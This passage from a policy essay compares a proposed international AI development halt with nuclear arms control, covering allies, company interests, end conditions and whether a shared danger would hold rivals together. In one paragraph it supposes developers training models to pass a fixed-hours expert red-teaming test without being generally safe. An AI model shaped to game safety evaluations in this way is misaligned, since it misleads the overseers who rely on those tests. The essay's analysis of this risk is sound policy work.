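America's allies resisted changes to its nuclear policy because its weapons protected them. An AI restraint coalition would largely avoid this obstacle, because the United States has not promised to defend any ally with superintelligence.

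Taiwan, though not a formal ally, would be an exception. The coalition would need the cooperation of Taiwan's chip industry, and the Taiwanese government could reasonably worry that Washington would make concessions to Beijing about the island to get a deal. According to People's Daily, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence".

### What the companies could demand

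Commercial interests ranked eighth among the obstacles to nuclear abolition, partly because contractors could still make money under New START. An AI halt would stop companies from building the product they are investing in.

They also have far more money at stake. Epoch AI puts worldwide capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, about what the entire American nuclear programme will cost over a decade. Most of the resistance would probably come from American companies, because China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

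Senator Kyl and his colleagues used the vote on New START to get a larger budget for warheads. AI companies and their supporters in Congress could likewise ask for tax breaks, compensation or protection from lawsuits, and the coalition could accept those concessions. Raising the training limit would be much worse. New START was useful as a ceiling even though Russia already met its warhead limit, but a training limit set well above today's largest models would let companies build the next generation, which the coalition is supposed to prevent.

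Companies could also influence the conditions for ending the halt. Finke expects them to put substantial effort into meeting those conditions, whatever the conditions are meant to achieve. For example, if a model passed when no expert could get harmful answers from it within a fixed number of hours, developers could train their models to pass without making them safe in general.

The companies might not all oppose restraint. Those with the best existing models could keep selling them without paying to develop the next ones or worrying about being overtaken. At the World Economic Forum in 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said they would favour slower development, though they doubted that an international agreement was feasible. This would be easy to say with no such agreement on offer, but no large nuclear contractor is known to have asked for fewer nuclear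 weapons.

### A start date without an end date

Like Obama's goal of abolition, the existing statements on AI have no deadline. Neither Xi's call to keep AI under human control nor the September promise to discuss its risks specifies what anyone must do and by when.

An agreement like the MIRI draft would reverse the problem, because its limits would apply immediately and the dispute would be about when to lift them. If the halt lasted until AI was safe, members might never agree that it was, but a fixed end date could arrive before anyone had made AI safe. Finke's five-year term is a compromise that at least forces governments to decide something. But the agreement would end by default, so a single government that wanted to resume development could wait for it to expire.

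### Would a shared danger be enough?

Supporters of a coalition have a good answer to much of this. The nuclear powers tried to limit weapons they feared in each other's hands, while an AI that escaped human control would threaten them all. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the proposed agreement to military alliances between enemies. Athens and Sparta fought together against Persia. The Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan, and Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, sided with the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it. If leaders thought superintelligence was as dangerous as Nazi Germany, they might bear losses that now look politically unacceptable. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40 percent of its annual output.

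The United States and China would not both have to be certain that superintelligence would be fatal. MIRI imagines that one is fairly confident of this and the other is unsure enough to hesitate.

Sceptics reply that Germany had already invaded the Soviet Union when Churchill made his offer, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence, and companies are making money from the systems that might lead to one. The American government also still attributes much of the danger to China. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said on his return from Shenzhen that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that believes this will see a halt as giving up its protection.

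MIRI concedes that people could dispute whether the threat is clear, external or possible to defeat, but expects it to become clearer with time. The historical examples are also all cases in which rivals did unite, so they cannot show how often rivals facing a common danger fail to do so. Members of those alliances fought by building up their forces, whereas an AI restraint coalition would ask its members to hold back.

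The alliance against Hitler is also an awkward precedent because Soviet spies were stealing the secrets of the American atomic bomb while the United States and the Soviet Union were fighting on the same side. Having a common enemy led the two countries to coordinate a war, but it didn't stop them from competing over the most important new weapon. An AI coalition would have to prevent that kind of competition, which is harder than coordinating a war.

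A disaster might change what governments are willing to do. Zaidi and Dafoe, in a study that Hatz reviews, find that between 1944 and 1951 leaders seriously considered proposals for international control that would normally have seemed naive. Yet the Baruch Plan failed, even though everyone had seen what the atomic bomb could do. Scher and colleagues want an agreement drafted before a disaster, so that governments don't have to start from nothing.
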